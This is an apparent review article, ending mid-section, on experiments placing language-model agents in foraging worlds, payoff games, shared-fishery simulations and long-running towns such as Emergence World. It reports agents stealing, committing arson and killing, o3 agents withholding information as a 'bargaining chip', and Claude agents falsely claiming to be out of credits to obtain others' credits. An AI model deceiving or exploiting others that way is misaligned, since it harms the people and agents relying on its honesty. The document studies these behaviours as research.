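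The killing rates changed little when the same prompt was used six weeks later. Sonnet 5 went from hitting 17.8 percent of animals to 19.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 38.7 to 39.4 percent. But removing four lines about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals, lowered both models' rates to between 3 and 4 percent. Adding filler text of the same length did not raise Gemini's rate again, so the shorter prompt length did not cause the drop.

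### Does scarcity increase theft?

The ecological models predict that when food is easier to find, foragers steal less from owners that resist. Moroni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they tested six levels of sugar in otherwise similar worlds. Attacks made up 4 to 5 percent of decisions on the poorest maps and 2 to 3 percent on the richest, which is the predicted direction.

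Age may explain part of that difference. Agents attacked most in their first few steps, in 5 to 6 percent of decisions, and least after 75 steps, in about 2 percent. Agents died sooner on poor maps, so young agents made a larger share of the decisions there. Comparing agents of the same age across maps would show whether scarcity itself had an effect.

Masumori and Ikegami's results cannot isolate the effect of scarcity either. Their starvation trials differed from the long runs in the amount of food, but also in the number of agents, the distance between them and the length of the test. To measure the effect of scarcity, they would have had to keep the two agents side by side and add food a little at a time.

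*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) varied scarcity in a group of five agents that shared a fishery and could vote to expel a member. The agents' willingness to sacrifice one another or themselves depended on how scarce fish were and on a single sentence of framing. Having food saved from earlier rounds made them much less inclined to expel anyone. This fits the idea that hunger makes conflict more likely, although expelling a member to reduce demand differs from stealing its food.

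The more precise predictions remain untested. None of these experiments varied how long fights last, which determines how scarce food must be before stealing is worthwhile, or handling time, which affects how often thieves challenge an owner.

Applying Dubois and Giraldeau's distinction between how often attacks happen and how aggressive individuals are also requires better data. Moroni and colleagues count 376,419 opportunities to attack and report that agents used 1.2 percent of them, but agents attacked in 7.6 percent of the decisions they made beside a neighbour. The count of opportunities probably includes steps in which an agent was walking to a distant square and the program did not prompt the model for a decision. The agent had no choice about attacking in those steps, so the 1.2 percent figure probably makes the agents look more peaceful than they were.

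### Does strength increase theft?

An animal that is likely to win a fight should be more willing to start one. In the world of Moroni and colleagues, the agent with more sugar almost always won. The agents did not know this rule and could not see how much sugar their neighbours had, but they still attacked slightly more often when they had the advantage. Agents with at least 100 more units than their neighbour attacked in about 2.6 percent of opportunities, compared with 0.8 percent for those that were slightly poorer. The rate rose again, to 1.5 percent, for agents more than 100 units poorer.

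Moroni and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that agents estimated their neighbours' strength, perhaps from memories of earlier fights. A simpler possible cause is that very rich and very poor agents both attacked more often, for whatever reason. Each agent knew its own sugar, and an agent with a large reserve is usually richer than its neighbour, so the same pattern would appear even if no agent estimated its neighbour's strength.

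The agents also rarely used their advantages. With full information, attacking would have been worth more than foraging in 45.6 percent of opportunities. Agents attacked in 1.41 percent of those cases and 1.03 percent of the others. Their caution was reasonable given what they knew, because an agent that thinks its chances are even risks its life by attacking, for a gain that may be no larger than what it could lose.

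Zhou and colleagues' rules made robbery more likely to succeed when the robber was stronger than the victim, but they gave every agent the same strength. Under their formula, a robber five points stronger than its victim would succeed 90 percent of the time instead of 60. Agents did differ in strength in a side experiment, which involved choosing hunting partners but not robbery. Some selfish agents in it preferred weaker partners because they planned to monopolise the food later.

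*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) puts agents of different strengths in a shared world where they can attack one another and starve. Strength increases both the damage an agent does and how efficiently it gathers food. A strong agent therefore has more to gain from fighting but less need to fight, so the ecological models give no clear prediction for it. Testing the effect of strength would require changing an agent's chances in a fight without changing its foraging.

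These experiments almost entirely leave out how owners respond to theft. Masumori and Ikegami's rules let an attacker kill outright, and in Moroni and colleagues' world every attack automatically led to a fight to the death. Agents in Zhou and colleagues' simulation could retaliate later, or give health points to a likely attacker, but victims could not choose how to respond during a robbery, and its outcome depended on relative strength and chance. In Brazilek and colleagues' game, the neighbour never appeared. None of these experiments measured whether language models defend food less when it is easy to replace, or whether they tolerate theft by hungrier agents. It is also unknown whether thieves would learn to avoid owners that fight back. This would be easier to study in longer-running societies such as Emergence World.

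## Language models in payoff games about mixing, free-riding and shared stocks

In the simulated worlds, agents had so many options that it was often hard to tell what a purely self-interested agent would have done. Simpler games remove most of that doubt because each player picks from a few actions and the rules set the payoff for every combination, so an experimenter can calculate the selfish choice in advance. None of the games below has exactly the payoffs of the producer-scrounger game, so each result applies to foraging only as far as that game's payoffs resemble those of foraging.

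### Can a model choose at random?

Ten identical foragers with the same instructions can split into searchers and watchers only if each chooses at random. In the example with patches of 20 seeds and a finder's share of 0.2, each should search with a probability of 0.317. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that this isn't easy for language models, even though they already pick their words partly at random.

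Foster used an uneven version of matching pennies. Row does better when the players' choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. The table gives the prizes in dollars, with Row's listed first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 10k, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row plays Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

The multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. Column's prizes do not depend on k, so at equilibrium Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and only Column's mix changes. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 10kq + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom. The two are equal when q = 1/k, so Column should play Left half the time when k is 2 and one time in eight when k is 8.

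Six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played both roles. With reasoning switched on, all six chose according to their own prize. As Row, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies when k was 8. People made the same mistake in a 2001 experiment, choosing Top 96 percent of the time.

When k was 2, the models' choices averaged close to the correct 50 percent, but the models weren't mixing. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, picked whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so its choices had to average 50 percent. Many replies calculated the equilibrium correctly and then settled on a single action. One reply from Gemma 4 said that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one."

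In a second task, which had no opponent, the model had to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. The models made a different error when they were shown their own past choices. When told to choose a letter one time in three, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs of ten decisions, whereas random choice at that probability would give about 12 such runs. When told to choose each letter with equal probability, five of the six models mostly alternated.

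In a foraging game, ten copies told to search with a probability of 0.3 would therefore probably all watch, and none would eat. Copies that can see their own past choices might alternate in step, with all ten searching in one round and none in the next. They would then search half the time and eat an average of 10 seeds each per round, more than the 6.34 expected if each randomised independently. A tester who looked only at the overall percentage might mistake this for a mixed strategy, but counting the searchers in each round would reveal the alternation.

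The order in which options are listed could also mislead a tester. Suppose searching is listed first for five of ten agents, watching is listed first for the other five, and every agent picks the first option. The group would split five-five, exactly as the formula predicts for a finder's share of 0.4, even though no agent had considered the payoffs.

The models' tendency to respond to their own prize would be less of a problem in a foraging game, because a larger finder's share should make foragers search more, whereas Row's prize shouldn't affect Row's behaviour at all. An agent that looked only at its own payoff would therefore change its behaviour in the right direction, but perhaps by too much, so a tester needs to check the size of the change as well as its direction.

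Foster also gave the models a tool that returned a random number. In the task with stated probabilities, the tool cut the average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. But in the game, the models could choose whether to use it, and Gemma 4 did so in only 7 percent of decisions when k was 4 or 8. Against four of the six models, an opponent who knew their habits could still have earned 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff.

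Foragers may not need to choose at random for long, because a flock can settle into fixed roles once its members' histories differ. In matching pennies, by contrast, a predictable player loses money.

### Copies that settle on equal shares

Two agents whose behavior has diverged may later converge. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play two repeated games. The first is a Cournot game, in which each player decides how much to produce and the price falls as total production rises. In their two-player example, an agent that produces x while the other produces y earns x(15 − x − y).

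At the Nash equilibrium, both agents produce 5 and earn 25 each. If both cut their output to 3.75, each would earn 28.1. But if one of them then raised its output to 5.625, it would earn 31.6 and its partner would earn 21.1.

Each agent began with an output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4. The other then followed, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. When Yao and colleagues forced one agent up to 5.625, the other went back to 5, and it returned to 3.75 once its partner had lowered its output again. Near the end, when few rounds remained for a partner to retaliate, the agents went back to the selfish choice.

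Yao and colleagues describe this with a weight that an agent puts on its partner's payoff, where 0 is selfish and 1 means the partner's payoff counts as much as its own. An agent that produces 4 against 5 acts as though the weight were 0.4. By the fifth round, the weight was 1 for both agents. They fitted the weights to the same choices the weights are meant to explain, so the weights only describe the behaviour, and other explanations could fit it too.

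The same measure works like relatedness when applied to foragers, so a weight of one half gives eight producers, as among full siblings. By searching, the tenth forager would give up 52 seeds and the others would gain 72 between them, so all ten would search only if the weight were at least 52/72, or about 0.72. These figures assume that the agents understand the payoffs.

The agents often appealed to fairness in their written reasoning. In a foraging game, scroungers eat more than producers at the stable split, so agents that care about equal outcomes may refuse to settle there and instead either take turns or all search.

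The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit went to the Nash equilibrium. In the second game, where agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, two agents that each valued the whole capacity at 2 would each bid 0.5 at equilibrium and make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they would get the same shares and make 0.9 each. The agents did learn to bid low, but they had been told in the prompt why low bids help everyone and advised to signal cooperation, match a low bid and punish a high one, so their low bids are mostly evidence that they can follow a strategy. Larger groups behaved erratically when they saw only the total of everyone's choices, even though the total was enough to calculate their payoffs.

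The Cournot game resembles scrounging in that an agent should produce less when others produce more. Production also lowers everyone else's returns, as drawing on a shared stock does, but nothing carries over to the next round. The game's most useful lesson for a foraging test is that agents who see only how many others searched may behave very differently from agents who also see what each forager ate.

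### Reasoning models that stop contributing

In a public goods game, players contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. A selfish player does best by contributing nothing, as in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a selfish forager's best choice depends on what the others do.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied the total contribution by 1.6 and divided it equally among the seven, so an agent got back 0.23 of each token it contributed.

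Before each round, agents chose between two groups. In one group, members could spend extra tokens to reward or punish one another. A reward cost the sender one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost the sender one and took three from the recipient. These costs create a second temptation, to let others pay for the enforcement. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

The table shows average contributions, the percentage of choices in which an agent gave 5 tokens or fewer, and the percentage in which it joined the group with sanctions.

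| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Gave 5 or fewer | Chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 97.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | 70.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 100 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 42.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 28.0 |

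The lower five rows are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They contributed less than the others, but only o1-mini and perhaps o1-preview could fairly be called free-riders. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept to a fixed, middling contribution. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's settings and reworded it as a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

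In the human experiment that the game was based on, people punished more often than they rewarded, by 1.66 to 1. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Punishing a free-rider is a little like fighting off a thief, since both parties lose something by it, so these models might also be slow to defend food. The comparison is loose, though, because a forager that drives off a thief also keeps its meal.

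A foraging game could test why o1-mini withheld tokens. If it calculated that contributing would lower its own payoff, it should search for food when most of the others are scrounging, because searching is then the selfish choice. If it simply tends to leave work to others, it should keep scrounging even when the group is short of food. Llama might keep searching even when almost everyone else is already doing so.

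### Help that costs nothing

A free-rider in a public goods game gains by keeping its own tokens. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that motive. Ten copies of a model started with different pieces of information, 100 in total. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for a piece or send one for free, and a sender kept its own copy. A public directory listed who held each piece. Sending affected only the recipient's earnings, and the prompt instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

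A simple hand-written program that asked for everything it needed, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed an average of 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues treat this measured output as the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 completed 34.4 tasks, or 17 percent of the ceiling. The weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 79 percent.

Two conditions each automated half of the exchange to test whether the models were unwilling or unable to cooperate. In one, the program sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the program answered every request and the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work.

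| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

All figures are percentages of the 204 tasks. When its answers were automated, o3 did nearly as well as the hand-written program, so it could do the work, but its agents were holding information back. About 39 percent of the private notes they wrote before acting mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 4. In one note, an o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip."

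Withholding explains o3-mini's results less well. The model answered 95 percent of requests in normal play, but completed only a third as many tasks when the program made the requests automatically. It may have received more requests than it could handle, or the automatic requests may have disrupted a routine that had worked.

Yadav and colleagues then paid agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they sent, and o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the benchmark. Spelling out the best procedure in the prompt raised it by 83 percent. General ability did not predict performance across the eight models, but eight is too few to rule out a link. Among the 41 models Kumar and colleagues tested, the larger ones were more cooperative.

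This game has the payoffs of a public good that players can provide at no loss to themselves. Sharing information doesn't use it up, so the game has no finder's share and nothing for a scrounger to take. It shows that an agent can behave uncooperatively without gaining anything, so a tester who sees an agent scrounge can't assume that it has calculated its own advantage. Automating one side of the exchange would also work in a foraging game, where a program could control nine of the foragers and leave a single choice to the model.

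### Arrangements that restore cooperation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked which rules lead self-interested models to cooperate. Six models played four games against one another in every combination. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the last two, a player has to reason through several steps to see that cooperation isn't in its own interest. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points.

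Without special rules, the newer models almost always defected, whether they reasoned first or not. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though it free-rode in about 80 percent of its public goods choices. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, it always gave more than 5 tokens. That game had 15 rounds, sanctions and no stated goal, and any of these could explain the difference. This difference is a good reason not to call GPT-4o, or any other model, a cooperator based on one game.

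In the next table, 0 percent is what the players earn if everyone defects and 100 percent is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

| Rule | How it works | All six models | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | Same partners, who can see past choices | 59 | 99 |
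| Reputation | New partners each round, with their past choices visible | 32 | – |
| Extended reputation | The same, plus the past choices of their earlier partners | 23 | – |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | Players can agree to pay one another for certain choices | 80 | 100 |

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages across games are more reliable than the result of any single match, and the order of the top three rules is uncertain.

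Reputation worked poorly, although in theory it can support full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. Giving the models more information about the past made the results slightly worse.

All four base games reward defection, so the defection rates are weak evidence about foraging. The theory applies to foraging much better. Tewolde and colleagues proved that when some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium, self-interested players can sustain it under repetition, extended reputation, mediation or contracts, provided the repeated games are likely enough to continue. In the foraging example, having everyone search is such an outcome because each of the ten foragers gets 20 seeds, more than anyone eats at the stable split.

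In a repeated game, a threat could keep all ten agents searching. Suppose they agree to go back to randomising permanently if anyone scrounges. An agent that scrounges while the other nine search eats 72 seeds, 52 more than it would get by searching. In every later round, it can expect 6.34 seeds instead of 20, a loss of 13.66. If there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, as in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, the game lasts four more rounds on average. The expected loss is then 54.6 seeds, slightly more than the gain, so the threat is just enough to deter scrounging. With a 75 percent chance of another round, the expected loss would be 41 seeds, and the agent would do better by scrounging.

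LLM agents that always search in a long game could therefore be kind, confused or entirely selfish. To use the one-round prediction as a benchmark, a tester has to make such threats ineffective, for example by grouping each agent with strangers every round and hiding everyone's past choices.

### Fishing from a shared lake

A group can also fail by taking too much from a stock that has to regrow. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built the best-known test of this with language models, the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If less than 5 tons is left, the stock collapses for good.

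The agents can take 50 tons a month (10 each) from a full lake without reducing the stock. If each took 12, the lake would hold 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, too little for the third month's catch. Over 12 months, agents that kept to 10 tons a month would catch 120 tons each, while agents that emptied the lake in the first month would get 20 each.

Most models from that time did that. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 of them in the fishery and in two equivalent settings, a pasture for sheep and a river that factories polluted. GPT-4o kept the resource alive for the full year in 53.3 percent of its runs, the highest rate. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7 percent, and most smaller models never kept it alive beyond the first month or two. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent. When a newcomer instructed to seek only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents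 that had fished together for three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent.

Piatti and colleagues also found that groups lasted much longer when prompted with universalization, the moral principle of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They concluded that most models had failed because they could not predict the long-term effects of their choices, and that the principle helped them do so.

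Later work casts doubt on the role of morality. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reprint the added sentence, which states that stocks will shrink if everyone takes more than a specified number. An agent could succeed by copying that number without any moral reasoning. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, compared several kinds of prompt and found that the number accounted for most of the improvement. Prompts with explicit figures consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

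The original claim that only the largest models succeed also no longer holds in general. Curvo and colleagues confirmed it for the older models, but Silverio et al. found that some recent small models, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, could sustain the stock. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that explicit limits helped older models most. GovSim is still in use, for example in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which runs it with groups of three and five.

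van Erven and colleagues also found that models trained to reason did better at GovSim than general models of similar size. This looks like the opposite of the public goods result, but the same skill could produce both. An agent that works through the consequences in GovSim discovers that emptying the lake will leave it with nothing to catch next month. In the public goods game, it discovers that each token it contributes brings back less than a quarter of a token. Better reasoning may therefore tell a tester more about whether an agent will find the selfish choice than about whether it will be kind.

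GovSim has the payoffs of a shared stock, so it has little bearing on a foraging game where new patches keep appearing whatever the agents do. If the food can run out, GovSim's lessons apply directly, and a tester should expect some groups to starve because they misjudged how fast the food regrows. The finding about numbers applies to both kinds of game. A foraging prompt that stated the best number of searchers would mainly test whether agents can follow a hint.

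Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to fish sustainably. This result probably doesn't carry over to foraging games with scrounging, because each additional agent that searches makes scrounging more profitable for the rest. A few agents that always search could therefore lead self-interested agents to search less, unless those agents copy what they see regardless of the payoffs.

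### Copying other agents' discoveries

The September 2026 study by Jha and colleagues comes closest to testing scrounging, but all three models in its 25-option game earned less per unit of text when they could watch their peers.

Each agent had only 4,096 tokens, or pieces of words, per round. Agents running on Qwen3-14B completed a choice in 98 percent of rounds when they were alone but only 81 percent when they could watch others, because they used up their tokens deliberating. Any foraging test that limits text could have the same problem, and a tester might mistake an agent that ran out of tokens for one that had decided to wait.

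Jha and colleagues tried two remedies. Reserving half of the budget for the choice itself solved Qwen's problem. Blocking observation and forcing agents to try something new in 15 percent of their rounds made GPT-OSS-20B's agents explore more widely. Neither change made agents with peers reliably better off than agents on their own.

In a second experiment, agents wrote and revised their own instructions, called skill files, for following complicated requests. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a file, test one, copy a peer's or do nothing. The agents played in groups of five, and all the agents in a group used the same model. GPT-OSS-120B's agents copied in 36 percent of rounds and GLM-5.3-Flash's agents in 8 percent.

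Copying let GPT-OSS groups use about a third fewer tokens for learning, partly because each copied file came with a score, so agents did not have to test it on 100 examples. GLM groups with access to peers improved sooner than solo learners, but the solo learners caught up by the end. With the same number of tokens, neither model was clearly more accurate with peers than without.

The groups also came to depend on very few discoveries. In GPT-OSS groups that could copy, all five final files usually descended from a single agent's first revision. Without copying, they descended from almost five separate first revisions. GLM groups kept 2.3 lines of descent on average.

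Jha and colleagues fixed the number of times an agent could copy at four and varied the timing. GLM agents that copied once in each quarter of the run finished 2.4 percentage points ahead of those that used all four copies in the first ten rounds. Peers need time to find something worth copying, just as a scrounger gains nothing by watching before anyone has found food.

These payoffs only partly match those of scrounging. Copying is worthwhile only if others search, but it takes nothing from the discoverer, so a discovery is more like a public good than a patch of seeds. The gap between 36 and 8 percent is the closest result so far to a difference in scrounging between two language models. However, it comes from six groups per model on one task, and it cannot show whether either model would refrain from copying if that deprived the discoverer.

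## Societies of agents left running for days or weeks

The payoff games ended within a hundred rounds or so, which left little time for feuds to develop or for agents to agree on rules. A few researchers have left groups of agents running for much longer, with no overall task except to stay alive and deal with one another.

The best known of these experiments is Emergence World, a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for up to 15 days of real time, with ten agents in each. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had the same roles in every town, such as explorer, conflict mediator and resource strategist.

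### How the town offered theft and arson

Each agent lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. To recharge, it had to go home and spend credits. Every agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant. It could also ask another agent for credits, or steal them.

Stealing, punching and arson were three of more than 120 tools that an agent could call. A theft took all of the victim's credits, up to ten. According to the tool's description, stealing was a crime, and the victim and any bystanders would know who had done it. Arson closed a building for four hours, so burning an agent's home could keep that agent from recharging. It was described as an extreme crime, for use "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", wording that both discourages arson and gives an agent in-character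 reasons to commit it.

The prompt was ambiguous about violence too. Each agent had to maintain an influence score, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, but also said that physical violence was criminal. The instructions for some roles also encouraged aggression. The conflict mediator's instructions recommended physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist's included "Take what you can".

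Akkil and colleagues counted each successful punch, theft or arson as a crime. They left out failed attempts and threats, and counted lies separately. They used a language model to flag suspicious statements in the logs, then checked those statements against the town's records. The last column below shows how often an agent falsely claimed to be out of credits. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's web post about the study, *Emergence World*, because the paper only plots them on a graph.

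| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | False claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days, and the GPT-5-mini agents within a week. GPT-5-mini's low crime count is weak evidence of restraint, because its agents neglected even their own survival.

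The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they made the most false claims of poverty, at 18. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it was about to shut down and needed a credit, when it still had credits to spend. Such lying is closer to scrounging than punching is, because the agent lives off others' earnings without using force. The count overstates the number of separate lies, because a lie told to five agents counted five times. The Claude agents also had 15 days to lie, while the Grok agents had about four.

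Survival distorts the crime totals in the same way. Gemini's 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's 183 in four both come to about 46 a day. Akkil and colleagues also published a cruder automatic count, which included lies, failed attempts and mentions of crimes. After six calendar dates, that count was 414 for the Grok town and 195 for the Gemini town. Gemini's total ended up higher because its agents survived longer and kept committing crimes.

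### Why ten agents count as one observation

The trouble in the Grok town began within hours. The intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, the resource strategist threatened the mediator and stole its credits. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed violations. Many of the 183 crimes were responses to earlier ones, and each of the ten agents was reacting to the other nine, so we can't treat every crime or every agent as independent evidence of what Grok tends to do.

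Suppose two models are identical, and a feud breaks out in half of their towns. A town with a feud has 300 crimes and a town without one has 20. If a researcher runs one town per model, there is an even chance that one model will look fifteen times as violent as the other. Treating each agent as a separate observation makes the error worse, because ten violent agents against ten peaceful ones looks like overwhelming evidence that the models differ. With five towns per model, luck would produce a feud in all of one model's towns and none of the other's only about once in 500 comparisons.

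Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times, and they report that the specific numbers varied but the general character of each town did not. This is some evidence that the differences between models were not luck. In the example above, three feuding towns for one model and three peaceful ones for the other would happen by chance only once in 32 comparisons. But they do not give the number of runs or the results of the other runs, so a reader cannot tell whether every Claude town had no crimes or some had a few dozen.

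In their limitations section, the researchers say that the results come from one representative run per condition. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and they ask readers not to treat the patterns as causal claims about the models. They also note that every town had the same ten roles, that they chose cheaper models over each company's best, and that counts of crimes and votes are imperfect measures of social behaviour. The Grok version they used does not reason before it answers.

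Some evidence suggests that a single run can be representative. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point. Of 37 measures of the whole world, such as how tightly connected its social network was, 32 were stable across the runs. But these agents could only exchange messages and posts, not starve, steal or burn down a house. Runs are likely to vary more in a world where an early death can change what follows. Some findings also failed to carry over when Alisch and colleagues changed the model. Pairs of agents that formed lasting ties in one run did so again in other runs more often than expected by chance, but only in the original setup.

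### The same model in mixed company

Emergence World's most widely applicable claim is that a model behaves differently when it shares a world with other models, which Akkil and colleagues call normative drift. The table compares violations as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Agents in the mixed town | Their violations | Rate in the mixed town | Rate among copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
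| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 219 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 10 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 | 0 |

These violations add up to 237, not the 352 in the company's post, and neither source explains the difference. Only 24 were thefts, 55 were arson, and the other 158 were punches or threats, which the prompt had listed as ways to gain influence. The crime counts are therefore a poor measure of kleptoparasitism.

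Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, and cites the Claude agents as an example. One Claude agent, Kade, committed all three of the Claude agents' violations on the tenth day. By then, a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade threatened Flora, then stole from it twice. The other Claude agent committed no violations.

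Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. If its rate had been the same in both towns, at three violations per 4,122 actions, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of a clean record there. Counting the three acts as a single outburst raises that chance to nearly two in three. The other nine agents in the Claude town also had clean records, but no one was burning down their homes. Kade may have been a retaliator all along, in the sense used in the models of stealing, with nothing to retaliate against until it met Flora.

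Grok's violation rate changed much more, falling to less than a tenth of what it was among copies of itself. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraining influence of more peaceful neighbours. But the agents' roles also changed. In the mixed town, Gemini agents held the roles of conflict mediator and resource strategist, two of the three that had started the fighting in the Grok town. A fairer comparison would use only the three roles that Grok agents held in both towns.

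Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the Kade role had a violation rate of 3.6 percent in the Grok town. But agents running on the same model also differ widely. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 percent, and the lowest belonged to the conflict mediator, whose instructions encouraged confrontation. With so few agents per model, one unusually aggressive agent can determine a model's average.

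Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The paper interprets this as a possible sign that the group was developing restraint, but Emergence AI's post explains it more simply by the deaths of seven of the ten agents.

In a shorter experiment, *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) put a mixed population of five small models into one economy for 30 rounds and ran each version five times. The agents spent energy on every word they generated and earned it back by answering exam questions. When the prompt told them to maximise the group's total energy instead of their own, they began donating to revive agents that had run out, and sometimes did not survive as a result. They rarely chose sabotage when it was available. Because the same five models always appeared together, the experiment cannot show how any of them would behave among copies of itself.

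### Giving and taking energy in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, varies the environment while using the same model throughout. Twenty agents, all running on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, started on a grid with 50 units of energy each. They lost one unit per step, regained energy by walking onto food, and lived for at most 100 steps. They could produce offspring, so a population could outlast its founders, and a run could continue for 3,000 steps. The experiment had eight conditions with five runs each.

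An agent could give energy to a neighbour or take up to all of the neighbour's energy. The rules neither prohibited nor penalised taking it. In an example prompt from the paper, each food item in view was worth 10 units. A purely selfish agent should have robbed often, since robbing a neighbour that still had its initial 50 units could yield five times as much energy as eating one food item.

The agents shared energy in every condition, while conflict, killing and deception were rare. The prompt gave most agents random personality traits, including some that made them disagreeable or domineering, partly to offset the cooperative habits that models acquire in training. It also described them as having no set goal and being free to cooperate, compete or fight.

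Agents could leave written notes on the grid for others to read and edit. They took energy from one another far more often when nobody could read the notes than in any other condition. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the loss of shared plans and records, which helped the agents coordinate.

Agents in *TerraLingua* were also more aggressive when food was abundant. These agents could see their last 20 steps instead of only one, but memory alone does not explain the result, because agents with the same memory and scarce food were less aggressive. Moroni and colleagues found the opposite in their version of Sugarscape, where attacks were most common on the poorest maps. The *TerraLingua* result does fit Dubois and Giraldeau's model, in which denser food leads to more aggression. However, the food was spread evenly when it was abundant and clustered when it was scarce, so its amount and layout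 changed together. Populations with abundant food survived for an average of 419 steps, compared with 755 for those with the same memory and scarce food.

### How far to trust the tags

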